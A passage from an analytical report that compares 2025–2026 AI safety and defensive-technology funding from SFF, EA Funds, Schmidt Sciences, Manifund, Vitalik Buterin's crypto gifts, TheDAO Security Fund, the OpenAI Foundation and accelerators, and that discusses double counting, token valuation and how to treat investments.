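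The conditional part consists of matching pledges. Each recipient chooses how many dollars it wants for each dollar it raises elsewhere, up to a maximum. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, for example, could receive 25 cents per outside dollar, up to $719,000, and had to raise almost $2.9 million by the end of September 2026 to claim the full amount. Other deadlines ran from December 2025 onwards, so some money in the 2025 total could reach recipients in 2026 and some might never be paid.

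The 2026 main round, which Tallinn and Moskovitz funded together, was nearly twice as large, at $63.13 million in 115 grants. About $9.0 million of Tallinn's share consists of matching pledges, based on the sum of individual entries published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz made no matching pledges.

| Round and donor | No matching condition | Conditional on matching | Total recommended |
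|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Tallinn | $24.6 million | $9.7 million | $34.3 million |
| 2026, Tallinn | $25.1 million | $9.0 million | $34.1 million |
| 2026, Moskovitz | $29.0 million | $0 | $29.0 million |

Tallinn gave nearly the same amount in both rounds, and all of the growth came from Moskovitz joining as a donor. Excluding the matching pledges, Moskovitz gave more than Tallinn in 2026. SFF's growth therefore doesn't show an increase in crypto-derived giving, even if all of Tallinn's money counts as crypto wealth.

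SFF's forecasts have been much too low. It expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million in the 2025 round and $14 million to $28 million in the 2026 main round. The 2026 result was more than twice the top of the range, even after SFF reduced it from the $64.58 million it first announced. The list also omits some applicants whom recommenders favoured. Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, which operates the process, acknowledged that it had not facilitated some grants that evaluators recommended.

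SFF's 2026 total could still rise. SFF planned smaller rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million for each. It expected to announce the results in November but had listed none of them by the middle of that month. At the planned size, these rounds would bring the total to between $70 million and $76 million, though most of the increase would probably go to work outside AI safety. SFF's main rounds also include grants outside the field, some of them for longevity research, so their totals are an upper estimate of the AI safety money recommended through those rounds.

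SFF's grant lists do not include all of Tallinn's giving. SFF's total for 2024 was $41 million, but Tallinn reported $51 million in grants to working organizations that year, so he probably gave at least $10 million by other routes. SFF's donors can make grants that the S-Process did not endorse. Tallinn has also promised at least $5 million, separate from the 2026 grant total, towards a prize for starting mutual safety inspections between leading AI laboratories.

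### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

The smaller funders with public records hardly affect the overall comparison. The Long-Term Future Fund, Schmidt Sciences and Manifund together gave about $17 million in 2025, less than the $26.7 million difference between Coefficient's own total and its AI fund's list. But they support many individuals and new projects that larger funders might miss. Their records have some of the same problems as those of the larger funders.

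The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and later became part of EA Funds, which runs several donation funds. It gave about $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024. Its giving fell to $1,156,340 in 2025, across 20 grants. EA Funds' public database and its separate chart of payments show the same 2025 total, so it is one of the better-supported numbers in the field.

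The two records disagree for other years. Over the fund's lifetime, the database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million, while the chart shows 823 worth $35.5 million. One reason may be that EA Funds created the database only for its public grants. For 2026, the database listed $0.69 million by the start of November, compared with $1.52 million in the chart. Two weeks earlier, the database had listed $0.3 million, before EA Funds added seven grants from the first quarter.

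EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, when it had about $3.7 million left. Around $2.8 million was for existing applicants, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million was to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Counting this $3.7 million both as a payment by the old fund and in the totals for Lightcone Commons and the new fund would count the same money twice.

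EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund supports individuals, new organizations and new projects at existing ones. EA Funds says grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000. None of the fund's grants had appeared in the public database by November 2026, though EA Funds had promised a first quarterly report before the end of the year.

### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation financed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave about $10 million to 27 AI safety research projects in 2025. It funds many areas of science, including work to speed up AI's capabilities. It does not give defensive technology or effective altruism as the reason for its grants, so under the purpose rule it counts as neither a d/acc-aligned donor nor an effective-altruist funder.

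Schmidt Sciences has published little about its 2026 grants. It has named a second group of 21 projects, which study the computing power AI systems use while answering questions, but has not published an award date or a dollar total for them. Announcements from the University of Texas at Austin and Stanford suggest that these awards date from early 2026. Schmidt Sciences also closed three calls for proposals that year, on trustworthy AI, interpretability and the safety of systems with several AI agents. It had planned to decide the first two by the summer, but had named no winners for any of the three by the start of November.

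Manifund estimates the foundation's 2026 giving at $20 million. Google DeepMind advertised up to $10 million for the call on multiple agents, which was the maximum from five funders together. Crediting it all to Schmidt Sciences would inflate the foundation's total, and counting it once for each funder would give a combined total of $50 million instead of $10 million.

### Manifund's own grants

Manifund tracks other funders and also runs a platform where people post project proposals and donors choose which to support. Some donors give money to regrantors, who decide independently how to spend it. About $5.9 million went to 144 projects in 2025, and about $7.05 million went to 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be around $8.5 million.

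Manifund makes everything on its platform public, so missing grants are less of a concern than at Coefficient, but it is difficult to work out whose money it is. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, about 30 percent of the platform's total. In the first ten months of 2026, it made another $2.77 million through Manifund, about 39 percent of the total for that period. Adding the fund's total to Manifund's would count those grants twice.

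## Vitalik Buterin's giving: statements, blockchain records and token prices

Unlike Coefficient and SFF, Buterin does not publish a list of his grants, so an estimate of his giving has to combine his own statements, transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, and the accounts of charities that received his money. None of these gives a yearly total. His statements mostly describe plans, and the blockchain shows tokens moving between wallets without showing why. The charities' accounts are in dollars, but the spending they record may come years after he gave the tokens.

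### The January 2026 allocation

On 30 January 2026, Buterin said he had withdrawn 16,384 ether to spend over the next few years on open-source technology that users can inspect and verify. *Vitalik Buterin ETH sales hit $35 million, exceeding planned 16,384 ETH allocation* (The Block, 2026) reports that he wanted to support a "full stack" of hardware and software, from secure chips and operating systems to tools for finance, communication, governance and biotech. He called the withdrawal his "own share of the austerity" because the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the blockchain's development, was tightening its budget.

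At January's price of about $2,710 per ether, the 16,384 ether Buterin had set aside were worth $44.4 million. The price then fell, and within days ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin offloads $1.16m of ether* valued the same coins at $38.5 million. By 26 February Buterin had sold 17,196 ether, 812 more than he had set aside, for about $34.96 million. At the average sale price of $2,033, the original 16,384 coins brought in $33.3 million, a quarter less than their value in January.

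| Value of the 16,384 ether | Total | Per year over three years | Per year over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At $2,710, around the withdrawal | $44.4 million | $14.8 million | $8.9 million |
| At $2,033, the average February sale price | $33.3 million | $11.1 million | $6.7 million |
| At $1,816, a low point in late February | $29.8 million | $9.9 million | $6.0 million |

The average covers a wide range of prices. Buterin sold 6,958 ether for $14.78 million, or about $2,124 each, while the market price dropped from $2,360 to $1,825. He later sold 1,869 ether for $3.67 million, or about $1,964 each.

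Ether's price after February probably makes little difference to this budget, because Buterin had already sold more coins than he allocated. If he had kept all 16,384, they would be worth $24.6 million at $1,500 per ether and $49.2 million at $3,000.

Coinlive put Buterin's February sales at about 19,326 ether, 2,942 more than he had allocated. If the coins he sold after 26 February fetched around $2,000 each, his proceeds for the month were about $39 million. He may have enlarged the budget or sold the extra coins for another purpose.

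In March, Buterin said he had recently allocated about $40 million to d/acc goals, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026). This is almost certainly the same money as the January allocation, since both statements emphasize secure hardware and the amounts are close. Adding the two together would count it twice.

Not all of the money is for AI safety, even on a broad definition. Secure hardware would help against an AI that hacks computers, but open-source software for finance has a weaker connection to AI risk. According to MEXC, Buterin said that much of the $40 million was for secure hardware but didn't give an exact share. If 60 percent of $35 million went to secure hardware, that would be $21 million, or between $4 million and $7 million a year.

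### Withdrawals, sales and gifts

Buterin has given money away only when someone else receives it. If he withdraws ether and holds it elsewhere, he still owns it. If he sells it, he owns the proceeds in dollars or a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Reports of his February sales established that he had withdrawn and sold the whole allocation, but they documented only a small sum reaching anyone else.

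That sum went to Kanro, a biotech charity that Buterin founded in 2023. Grant (2026) traced the transaction in *Why Is Vitalik Buterin Selling ETH?*, written for Arkham, a company that matches wallets to their owners. On 2 February, Buterin exchanged 211.841 ether for 500,000 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, at about $2,360 per ether. The USDC went directly into Kanro's wallet. ForkLog reported that he sold 493 ether for about $1.16 million within the same few hours, so Kanro received about 43 percent of the proceeds.

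A public wallet can also reveal gifts that the donor never announced. In April 2022, Buterin sent 750 ether to a Ukrainian government appeal and another 750 to the Unchain Fund, a humanitarian charity, together worth about $5 million. Buterin did not publicize the gifts himself, according to Locke (2022), but the recipients did, and anyone could confirm the amounts on Etherscan, a website that displays Ethereum transactions.

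Blockchain records are much less informative about motives. Grant wrote that the proceeds of the February 2026 sales were meant to support the Ethereum Foundation's priorities, whereas The Block described them as Buterin's personal funding for open-source projects. The transactions are consistent with both accounts, but The Block's is more convincing because the projects Buterin listed extend well beyond Ethereum.

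Buterin said in 2023 that transfers from his wallet to cryptocurrency exchanges were almost always donations rather than cashing out, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin says he hasn't sold ether for personal gain since 2018* (2023). If he is right, counting only direct transfers to charities' known wallets would miss many gifts. But counting every exchange transfer as a gift would be just as unreliable, because the transfers alone do not identify the charities.

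Changes in Buterin's total holdings give a rough check on his gifts in ether. The Block put his holdings at roughly 250,000 ether in October 2023, and Arkham put them at just over 240,000 at the start of 2026. The net fall of about 10,000 ether would be worth $30 million at $3,000 per coin. He is therefore unlikely to have given away several hundred million dollars in ether from his known wallets between those dates, unless those wallets also received large amounts of ether. This check does not cover gifts in other tokens or gifts from wallets that trackers have not identified.

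Haig reported in *Vitalik Plans To Donate ERC-20 Holdings and Cease Investing In Web3 Projects* that Buterin promised in September 2024 to donate all the proceeds from his investments in other blockchain projects. Buterin said the money would go either to public goods for Ethereum users or to wider charity, such as biomedical research. These categories are too broad to count the promise towards d/acc or AI safety before the money reaches particular recipients.

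In November 2025, Buterin gave 128 ether each to the encrypted messaging apps Session and SimpleX Chat. At about $3,000 per ether, the two gifts were worth roughly $770,000 together. Private communication is part of his programme for decentralized technology, but it is only loosely connected to AI safety.

### The Shiba Inu tokens

Buterin's largest gift to an organization working on AI risk was a donation of Shiba Inu (SHIB) tokens to the Future of Life Institute. In 2021, the coin's creators had sent him half of its supply, unasked, so that they could use his name in their marketing. He destroyed 410 trillion of the tokens, sold some of the rest for ether, and gave about $50 million to GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to effective altruism. He then split the remaining tokens between the Future of Life Institute and CryptoRelief, a fund for Covid relief in India.

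People usually value a token gift by multiplying the number of tokens by the latest market price. CryptoRelief received 50 trillion SHIB and 500 ether, and Fortune (2021) valued them at over $1 billion, which implies a price of about $0.00002 per SHIB. Kris Marszalek, the chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, warned at the time that the fund would probably get much less because there were too few buyers for so many tokens.

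A charity that sells a large holding of tokens can receive far less than its face value. On some exchanges, people trade with a shared pool of tokens and dollars, and a formula sets the price so that the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars stays constant. As a simplified example, suppose a pool holds 1 trillion tokens and $20 million, which gives a price of $0.00002 per token. At that price, a charity's 50 trillion tokens have a face value of $1 billion. If the charity sells them all at once, the pool ends up with 51 trillion tokens and $20 million ÷ 51, or about $0.4 million. The charity receives the other $19.6 million, less than 2 percent of the face value.

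Selling slowly can raise far more than selling all at once. Suppose the charity sells 1 trillion tokens at a time, and new buyers restore the pool to its original state before each new sale. Each sale doubles the tokens in the pool and halves the dollars, so the charity receives $10 million per sale, or $500 million from 50 sales. These numbers are invented and leave out trading fees. A token gift has no single dollar value on the day it arrives because the amount it raises depends on how the recipient sells and how many buyers appear later.

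Buterin expected the Future of Life Institute to raise no more than $10 million to $25 million from its tokens, but it raised about $500 million. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* lists revenue of $549.5 million for the institute in 2021, which is consistent with his account. CryptoRelief also raised far more than it could have from a quick sale. CoinGape reported that CryptoRelief had sold over $400 million worth of its SHIB, about 40 percent of the original face value.

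The realized $500 million is the best measure of what Buterin's gift added to the institute's resources, because the face value includes money that no charity received and his own estimate was far too low. His estimate is still relevant to his intentions, because it shows that when he made the gift, he believed he was giving an amount similar to one of Tallinn's yearly totals and did not knowingly put half a billion dollars into one organization.

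### The break with the Future of Life Institute

In a post on X on 13 March 2026, Buterin distanced himself from the institute. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes much of his explanation. He wrote that in 2021 the institute had shown him a plan to reduce the risks from AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons, along with projects to promote peace and help people establish the truth. He argued that it had since turned to cultural and political action on AI, a different approach from the one he had agreed to fund.

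Buterin thought that large, well-funded political campaigns could provoke a backlash or lead to solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile". His main example was biosafety. He said the institute wanted to build safeguards into AI models and machines that make biological material, so that they would reject dangerous requests. He expected people to get around the safeguards, and thought supporters might then demand a ban on open-source AI and eventually back one trusted company in a bid for global dominance. He also objected that technology regulations often exempt national security agencies, even though government programmes can cause the accidents that the rules are meant to prevent.

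Buterin preferred air filtration, early detection of pandemics and secure hardware, with open designs that people anywhere could use. His position is therefore narrower than support for anything protective. For example, SecureDNA's screening of DNA orders relies on the kind of control he considers fragile. He might still value it as one layer of protection, since he objected to depending on such controls for everything.

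Buterin still praised the institute's declaration on "pro-human" AI for bringing together people with very different political and religious views. He also welcomed its research on how to stop AI from concentrating power.

The Future of Life Institute's published spending gives some support to his description. The current version of its *Finances* page reports $5.8 million for media and outreach in 2025. An earlier version put the 2024 share at 11 percent of a $17 million budget, or about $1.9 million. Media spending therefore roughly tripled in a year, but the whole budget grew to $46.2 million, so media's share rose only from 11 to about 13 percent. That small rise is uncertain because the 2024 figures are approximate and unaudited.

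The Future of Life Institute also funds some cultural projects. Its *2025 Grants* page lists a faith-based initiative in Utah, online videos about AI, and a project on AI and family life. Other grants paid for research and advocacy on AI risk and for fellowships that start people on careers in European AI policy. None of the eight grants described there is for building defensive hardware or preventing pandemics, but the page covers only some of that year's grants.

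### Who gets credit for the institute's grants

The institute gave $26.7 million to charitable organizations in 2025, according to its audited accounts. The grants on its 2025 page add up to less because the page leaves out many made through separate calls for proposals, which the institute lists elsewhere. Some of the $26.7 million may have gone to work other than AI safety, since the institute also works on nuclear and biological risks. Its grantmaking roughly tripled from 2024, when grants came to about 49 percent of $17 million, or $8.3 million.

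Buterin's gift almost certainly paid for most of this. The institute raised only $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024, covered its deficit from its endowment, and did little fundraising in 2025. It now says part of the 2021 gift serves as an endowment, but it doesn't publish how much of each grant came from that money. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* shows assets of only $6.35 million on the institute's 2024 tax return, so another organization may hold most of the endowment.

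If the gift is counted when it left Buterin, he gave about $500 million in 2021, more than Coefficient's $351 million for 2025, and nothing through the institute in 2025. If the money is counted when it reaches other organizations, the institute gave $26.7 million in 2025. The gift could also be spread over the period it is meant to support. Over ten years, it comes to $50 million a year, close to the institute's total spending in 2025, but the ten-year period is arbitrary.

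The second method works best for comparing recent funding because it shows how much other organizations received in 2025 and treats the institute as a grantmaker in its own right. A long-run total should include either Buterin's original gift or the institute's grants, not both.

Under the purpose rule, the institute's grants belong in neither the d/acc column nor the effective altruist column. Buterin gave the tokens without conditions, two years before he proposed d/acc, and he now disagrees with much of what they pay for. The institute describes him as its largest donor "by far", but says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Tallinn is one of its five board members, though this alone does not make the institute an effective altruist funder.

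Under the wealth rule, most of the $26.7 million is crypto-derived money, because it came from SHIB. It belongs in an estimate of how much AI safety work Buterin's gifts have made possible, but not in an estimate of how much d/acc donors choose to spend on AI safety. The choice of estimate matters a great deal because the institute's 2025 grants were larger than any yearly share of Buterin's 2026 allocation.

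### Balvi and Kanro

CryptoRelief later returned part of its SHIB money so that Buterin could direct it to pandemic research. In January 2022 it sent back $100 million, which he used to create Balvi. The following year, CryptoRelief's founder, Sandeep Nailwal, announced that he would return another 90 million USDC, and Buterin promised $10 million of his own. These sums total about $200 million, all but $10 million of it from the original SHIB donation.

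Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research* called the $90 million a grant from Nailwal to Buterin. Someone compiling a database of donations who took this description literally would list Nailwal as a large new donor. They might also record Buterin's 2021 donation to CryptoRelief and Balvi's later grants to universities, counting the same money three times.

Balvi has quickly funded Covid research that other funders considered too early or too unusual. TechStory reported that Balvi gave $9.4 million to the University of Maryland for research that includes disinfecting air. Balvi also gave $15 million to the University of California San Diego and $2.5 million to RaDVaC, a group that develops open-source vaccines. These three grants total $26.9 million, about 13 percent of the $200 million.

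The purpose of Buterin's giving through Balvi is clearer than the purpose of his gift to the Future of Life Institute. When he announced Balvi's first round of grants, he described the future of biological defence as decentralized, open and collaborative, according to CoinGape. In March 2026 he presented one of Balvi's projects, a Covid vaccine from the Indian company PopVax, as an example of d/acc in practice. MEXC's *Vitalik Backs PopVax’s Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* (2026) reported that developers had used AI to design the vaccine and that it was heading for clinical trials in Australia. Balvi therefore counts as a d/acc funder under the purpose rule, even though it began before Buterin coined the term.

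The vaccine's progress in 2026 may have relied on money Balvi gave several years earlier, because vaccine development takes a long time. Balvi does not seem to have published yearly spending for 2025 or 2026. If Balvi and Kanro had received all $200 million and spent it evenly from 2022 through 2026, they would have paid out $40 million a year. They could have paid much less in recent years if most of the grants came early or if much of the money remains unspent.

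The money going into Kanro is better documented than the money going out. In January 2025, Buterin sold joke cryptocurrencies that strangers had sent to his wallet and gave the $2.5 million in proceeds to Kanro. He transferred another $500,000 in February 2026. Both transfers show that Buterin set money aside for charity, but not that a laboratory or company received it in the same year.

Payments by Balvi and Kanro should count when they reach outside recipients, to treat both groups of donors alike. The estimates for Coefficient count grants, not the money Tuna and Moskovitz first put into the Good Ventures Foundation. Counting Buterin's transfers to Kanro would measure his giving at an earlier step than theirs.

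### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

The records support only a partial estimate of Buterin's recent giving, and some of the sums overlap.

| Money | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers from Buterin to Kanro | $2.5 million | $0.5 million by February |
| Gifts to Session and SimpleX Chat | About $0.8 million | – |
| January 2026 allocation, spread over three to five years | – | About $7 million to $15 million |
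| Balvi's and Kanro's payments to recipients | Unknown | Unknown |
| Future of Life Institute's grants, outside the d/acc column | $26.7 million | Not yet published |

The transfers to Kanro may fund later payments by Kanro, so including both rows in a total could count the same money twice. The $500,000 transfer in 2026 may also be part of the January allocation, which included biotech. Without the institute's grants, the gifts identified for 2025 total about $3.3 million, even counting the money for Kanro when Buterin sends it. Most of that is for biomedical work, so it would belong in a comparison that also includes Coefficient's $65 million for biosecurity that year.

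Spreading the allocation over the several years planned gives $7 million to $15 million for 2026, before any spending by Balvi. Buterin could spend much more or less than an equal share in the first year. If the entire allocation were counted in 2026, none of it could be counted in later years. The 2026 figure would then be $33.3 million, the value of 16,384 coins at February's average sale price.

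## Foundations, accelerators and investors in defensive technology

Buterin's 2026 allocation comes to $7 million to $15 million a year, and several institutions with an interest in defensive technology have far more to spend. Two crypto institutions mainly fund Ethereum's security. The OpenAI Foundation has a programme that includes biological and cyber defence, and accelerators and investors back companies that sell protective products. Very little of this money clearly counts as d/acc funding, and some of it is invested rather than donated.

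### Money that protects Ethereum

TheDAO Security Fund uses money left unclaimed after a theft in 2016. That year more than 11,000 people invested about $150 million in The DAO, a fund run by smart contracts, which are programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hold and move money automatically. An attacker found a flaw in the code and drained about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency. Most Ethereum users accepted a change to the blockchain that let investors recover their money, but some never claimed it. In January 2026 seven curators, including Buterin, turned the unclaimed ether into a permanent fund for Ethereum's security.

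According to Crypto Valley Journal's *The DAO relaunches as Ethereum Security Fund with 220 million dollars* (2026), the fund had 69,420 ether to stake, then worth about $207 million, and a separate $13.5 million for direct grants. Staking means locking up ether to help run the blockchain in return for regular payments in ether. The fund plans to keep its staked coins and give away the payments. Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) puts the expected return at 3.5 to 4 percent, or about $8 million a year.

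That dollar figure depends on the price of ether. At 3.5 to 4 percent a year, 69,420 ether earns 2,430 to 2,777 ether annually. That income is worth $7.2 million to $8.3 million at about $2,980 per ether, the price used in the $207 million valuation. At the late-February low of $1,816, it would be worth $4.4 million to $5.0 million.

Gitcoin also lists the fund's "matching pool" as more than $220 million, but the fund intends to keep nearly all of that. Even if the curators spent the whole direct-grant pool in the first year, grants would total about $21.5 million at January's price. Counting the $220 million as yearly giving would overstate the fund's grants at least tenfold.

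The term "matching pool" comes from quadratic funding, one of the fund's methods for choosing projects. Quadratic funding gives more weight to the number of people who support a project than to the size of their donations. In the standard formula, a project's target is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, and the pool pays the difference between the target and the donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, so the target is $10,000 and the pool pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the target is $100 and the pool pays nothing. When the pool is too small to cover every project, the organizers scale the payments down. The published total for a round may include both the donations and the match, in which case adding it to the fund's own grants would count the match twice.

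The fund's ether belonged to The DAO's investors, and the curators will still honour valid claims to it. Buterin helps to oversee the fund but did not donate the ether. The fund's grants count as crypto-derived money under the wealth rule, but they are harder to classify under the purpose rule because their purpose is to secure one blockchain. Crypto Valley Journal lists eight areas of work, including smart contract security, incident response and security education, and all eight concern Ethereum.

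The fund is best shown on a separate line, because most of the benefit goes to people who hold or use ether. Some of these grants could arguably count as public protection. Methods for finding flaws in smart contracts may work on other software, thefts from Ethereum hurt ordinary users as well as professional traders, and Buterin's list of technologies to support includes secure tools for finance. But AI companies also spend money on securing their own systems, and nobody adds that to the effective altruist total, so it would be inconsistent to credit the d/acc side with Ethereum's security budget.

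The Ethereum Foundation's grants raise the same question on a smaller scale. The foundation's *Funding Coordination* describes a $2 million round of academic grants for 2025, for research that would strengthen Ethereum. The previous round supported 41 projects on subjects such as cryptography, security and how computers on the network reach agreement. In October 2025 the foundation also announced a joint scheme with the company Keyring Network to fund privacy work. Privacy tools are easier to count as protection for the public than repairs to Ethereum's code, since people can use them for messages and identity as well as payments.

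Some of Buterin's money may replace grants the Ethereum Foundation would otherwise have made, since he described his January withdrawal as his share of the foundation's austerity. If the foundation cut $5 million of work on secure software and Buterin paid for the same work, his giving would rise by $5 million but the projects would be no better off. Some projects were short of money that winter. In February 2026 the foundation wrote that the libp2p project, which makes networking software that several Ethereum programs depend on, had put out a call for help.

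The foundation also looks for other donors to share the cost of its grants and its own projects. A jointly funded project could therefore appear in two funders' accounts, and each might report the full budget instead of its own share.

### Gitcoin and the Foresight Institute

Gitcoin is closer to d/acc in its aims. Owocki argued that the Ethereum community should be the main funder of d/acc, partly because d/acc's success would make Ethereum more valuable. That motive mixes public benefit with the interests of ether owners. His map of the field includes deepfake detection, tools against surveillance, and software whose correctness can be proved mathematically, but also community energy and local food production. A funding total for everything on the map would therefore include much work that has little to do with AI safety.

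The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports early-stage science and technology, makes grants for AI projects. Its latest call for proposals covered AI that runs on local computers, tools for coordination and accountability, and scientific research built around AI. Recipients must release their work as open source and can spend no more than 10 percent of a grant on overhead. According to Manifund, a typical grant is $30,000 to $100,000, though larger ones are possible.

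Thirty grants of this size would total between $0.9 million and $3 million, and a hundred would total at most $10 million. The call closed on 31 October 2026, with decisions expected about three months later, so none of its grants should count towards 2026.

Foresight's interest in local computing and open source overlaps with d/acc, but this does not establish why its donors give. Foresight may also be passing on money from funders already included in the comparison. If so, its grants would show where that money went but would not add to the total.

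### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI, and almost all its wealth is a stake in that company. According to a New York Times report on the foundation's latest tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the assets of any other American charity. The foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations.

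Most of the $41 million probably came from the People-First AI Fund, a $50 million programme that the foundation launched in 2025 to help community nonprofits explore AI. Manifund counts none of the foundation's 2025 giving as AI safety.

Its work on defence began in 2026. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, set out a programme that he compared to the hydrants, fire codes and circuit breakers that made fire and electricity safer. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme, which has four areas:

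- biological defence, including protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and early detection of outbreaks
- cyber defence, especially for important organizations that cannot afford to protect themselves
- the safety of AI models, including independent testing and research on keeping them under human control
- the effects of AI on young people

In June 2026 the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants under this programme. The much larger sums in later reports about the foundation cover all of its programmes.

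| Date | What the figure covers | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | All programmes | About $41 million | Awarded |
| June 2026 | AI resilience only | More than $130 million | Being finalized |
| Late September 2026 | All programmes | $815 million | Announced |
| Late September 2026 | All programmes | More than $750 million | Approved agreements |
| Late September 2026 | All programmes | Nearly $200 million | Paid |
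| Early December 2026 | All programmes, past eight months | $1 billion | Approved commitments |
| Early December 2026 | All programmes | Hundreds of millions | Paid |

The September figures come from Manifund, which took them from Inside Philanthropy. The December figures come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing. Zaremba wrote in June that the foundation expected to invest more than $1 billion over the following year. The foundation measures progress towards that goal by the agreements it approves, so it could reach $1 billion long before recipients receive the money.

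Medical research accounts for a large part of the total. The foundation's first $100 million of science grants went to a programme on Alzheimer's disease, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. Together, the two programmes come to at least $225 million, compared with $130 million for AI resilience. If the resilience grants are among the $815 million of announced commitments, they make up about 16 percent of that amount.

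The amount paid for AI resilience is even less certain. By late September, the foundation had paid a little over a quarter of the money in its approved agreements across all programmes. The same fraction of $130 million would be about $35 million. The true figure could be much lower, since the foundation was still finalizing the grants in June, or higher, if it paid many of them in full.

Not all of the $130 million is for defensive technology. The foundation has not published how it will divide the money among the four areas. As an illustration, equal shares would give biological and cyber defence $65 million together, or $97.5 million with model safety included. Manifund estimates that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, almost twice the amount it was finalizing in June.

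A list of recipients would answer most of these questions. By the start of November the foundation had not published one for AI resilience, though Zaremba had promised to share the grants soon. By contrast, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names all 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million in the second round of the People-First AI Fund. The list's absence may be due more to a small team and unfinished agreements than to a policy of secrecy, but until it appears, the $130 million figure is much weaker evidence than Coefficient's or SFF's grant lists.

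The foundation is also easy to confuse with the company it controls. Teraz.sk's August article *OpenAI podporí výskum proti zneužitiu AI na výrobu biologických zbraní* (2026) says in its headline that "OpenAI" will support research to prevent the use of AI to make biological weapons. This could mean a grant from the foundation or spending by the company, and an analyst who recorded it separately might count part of the $130 million twice.

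### Where the OpenAI Foundation belongs

The foundation's money comes from an AI company, so under the wealth rule it is not crypto-derived. The purpose rule is harder to apply because Zaremba's programme resembles d/acc in several ways, especially in its preference for defences, such as air cleaning, that work against any germ. Someone who reads "defensive technology" broadly could put the whole $130 million in the d/acc column. That is 9 to 19 times the yearly value of Buterin's allocation, and most of the column would then be OpenAI's money.

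That reading leaves out Buterin's aim of avoiding concentrated power. The OpenAI Foundation controls one of the most powerful AI companies, and its biological programme aims partly to make dangerous expertise, equipment and materials harder to obtain, a kind of control that Buterin considers fragile. More importantly, the foundation describes its overall purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and much of its giving pays for health research and community projects. It does not present defensive or decentralized technology as the reason for its giving as a whole.

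The OpenAI Foundation has some links to effective altruism through its staff and board. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Trefethen, who leads its life sciences grants, previously ran a similar programme at Coefficient Giving. In September the foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, to its board. These links may influence what it funds, but people who change jobs don't bring their former employer's donors or decisions with them. The foundation neither grew out of effective altruism nor relies on one of the movement's organizations to choose its grants, so it belongs in a third category, separate from d/acc-aligned donors and effective-altruist funders.

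### Accelerators

Accelerators help people start organizations, usually with training, introductions and money. Entrepreneur First, whose "def/acc" programme has the closest link to Buterin's idea, normally invests in the companies it helps. In October 2026 it and BlueDot Impact announced Fulcrum, an AI safety programme that begins with a seven-day online challenge. BlueDot will consider giving grants to people who finish, and Entrepreneur First will consider them for fellowships and investments. A founder could therefore receive both a grant that counts as effective altruist giving and an investment that may not count as giving. Neither organization had published amounts for the programme by the start of November.

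Halcyon Futures supports work on AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity through both grants and investments. It offers up to $500,000 to people changing careers and up to $3 million to new nonprofits, and it invests up to $5 million, sometimes much more, in companies. Manifund reports that Halcyon has helped launch 30 organizations and companies, which have since raised $500 million.

The $500 million came from later investors and donors, not from Halcyon. It averages nearly $17 million per organization, which suggests that these organizations have been successful at raising money. If Coefficient gave $10 million to a nonprofit that Halcyon had helped to start, that amount would appear in both Coefficient's grants and Halcyon's record of later funding. BlueDot's similar figure for its Incubator Week is more than $10 million in outside funding across 50 participants.

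Effective altruist funders have also begun to look for founders on a larger scale. In September 2026, Coefficient opened Project Tailwind, a call for people to start AI safety organizations. It offers $200,000 to $2 million for the earliest stage, $2 million to $20 million for the next, and $20 million to more than $200 million for organizations ready to expand. A $200 million award would be six times what Buterin's allocation brought in at February's average price. These are possible award sizes rather than a budget, so they will count toward the total only when Coefficient makes the awards.

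### When an investment counts as giving

Unlike a donor, an investor receives shares and may later sell them for more than they cost. Investors may still act partly for the public benefit, and may accept a lower return to help a company whose products would protect people. Any total that includes investments needs a rule for how much of the money to count as giving.

For example, suppose an investor puts $10 million into a company that makes tamper-resistant chips. The company has a 60 percent chance of failing and returning nothing, a 30 percent chance of returning $10 million, and a 10 percent chance of returning $30 million. The expected return is 0.3 × $10 million + 0.1 × $30 million = $6 million, so the investor would lose $4 million on average.

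| Treatment | Amount counted as giving |
|---|---|
| Exclude the investment | $0 |
| Count it in full | $10 million |
| Count only the expected loss | $4 million |

Excluding the investment is simple and avoids treating a business decision as charity, but it ignores the $4 million the investor is willing to lose. Counting it in full shows how much money the company can spend, but it would make a profitable investment firm look as generous as a foundation that gave away the same amount.

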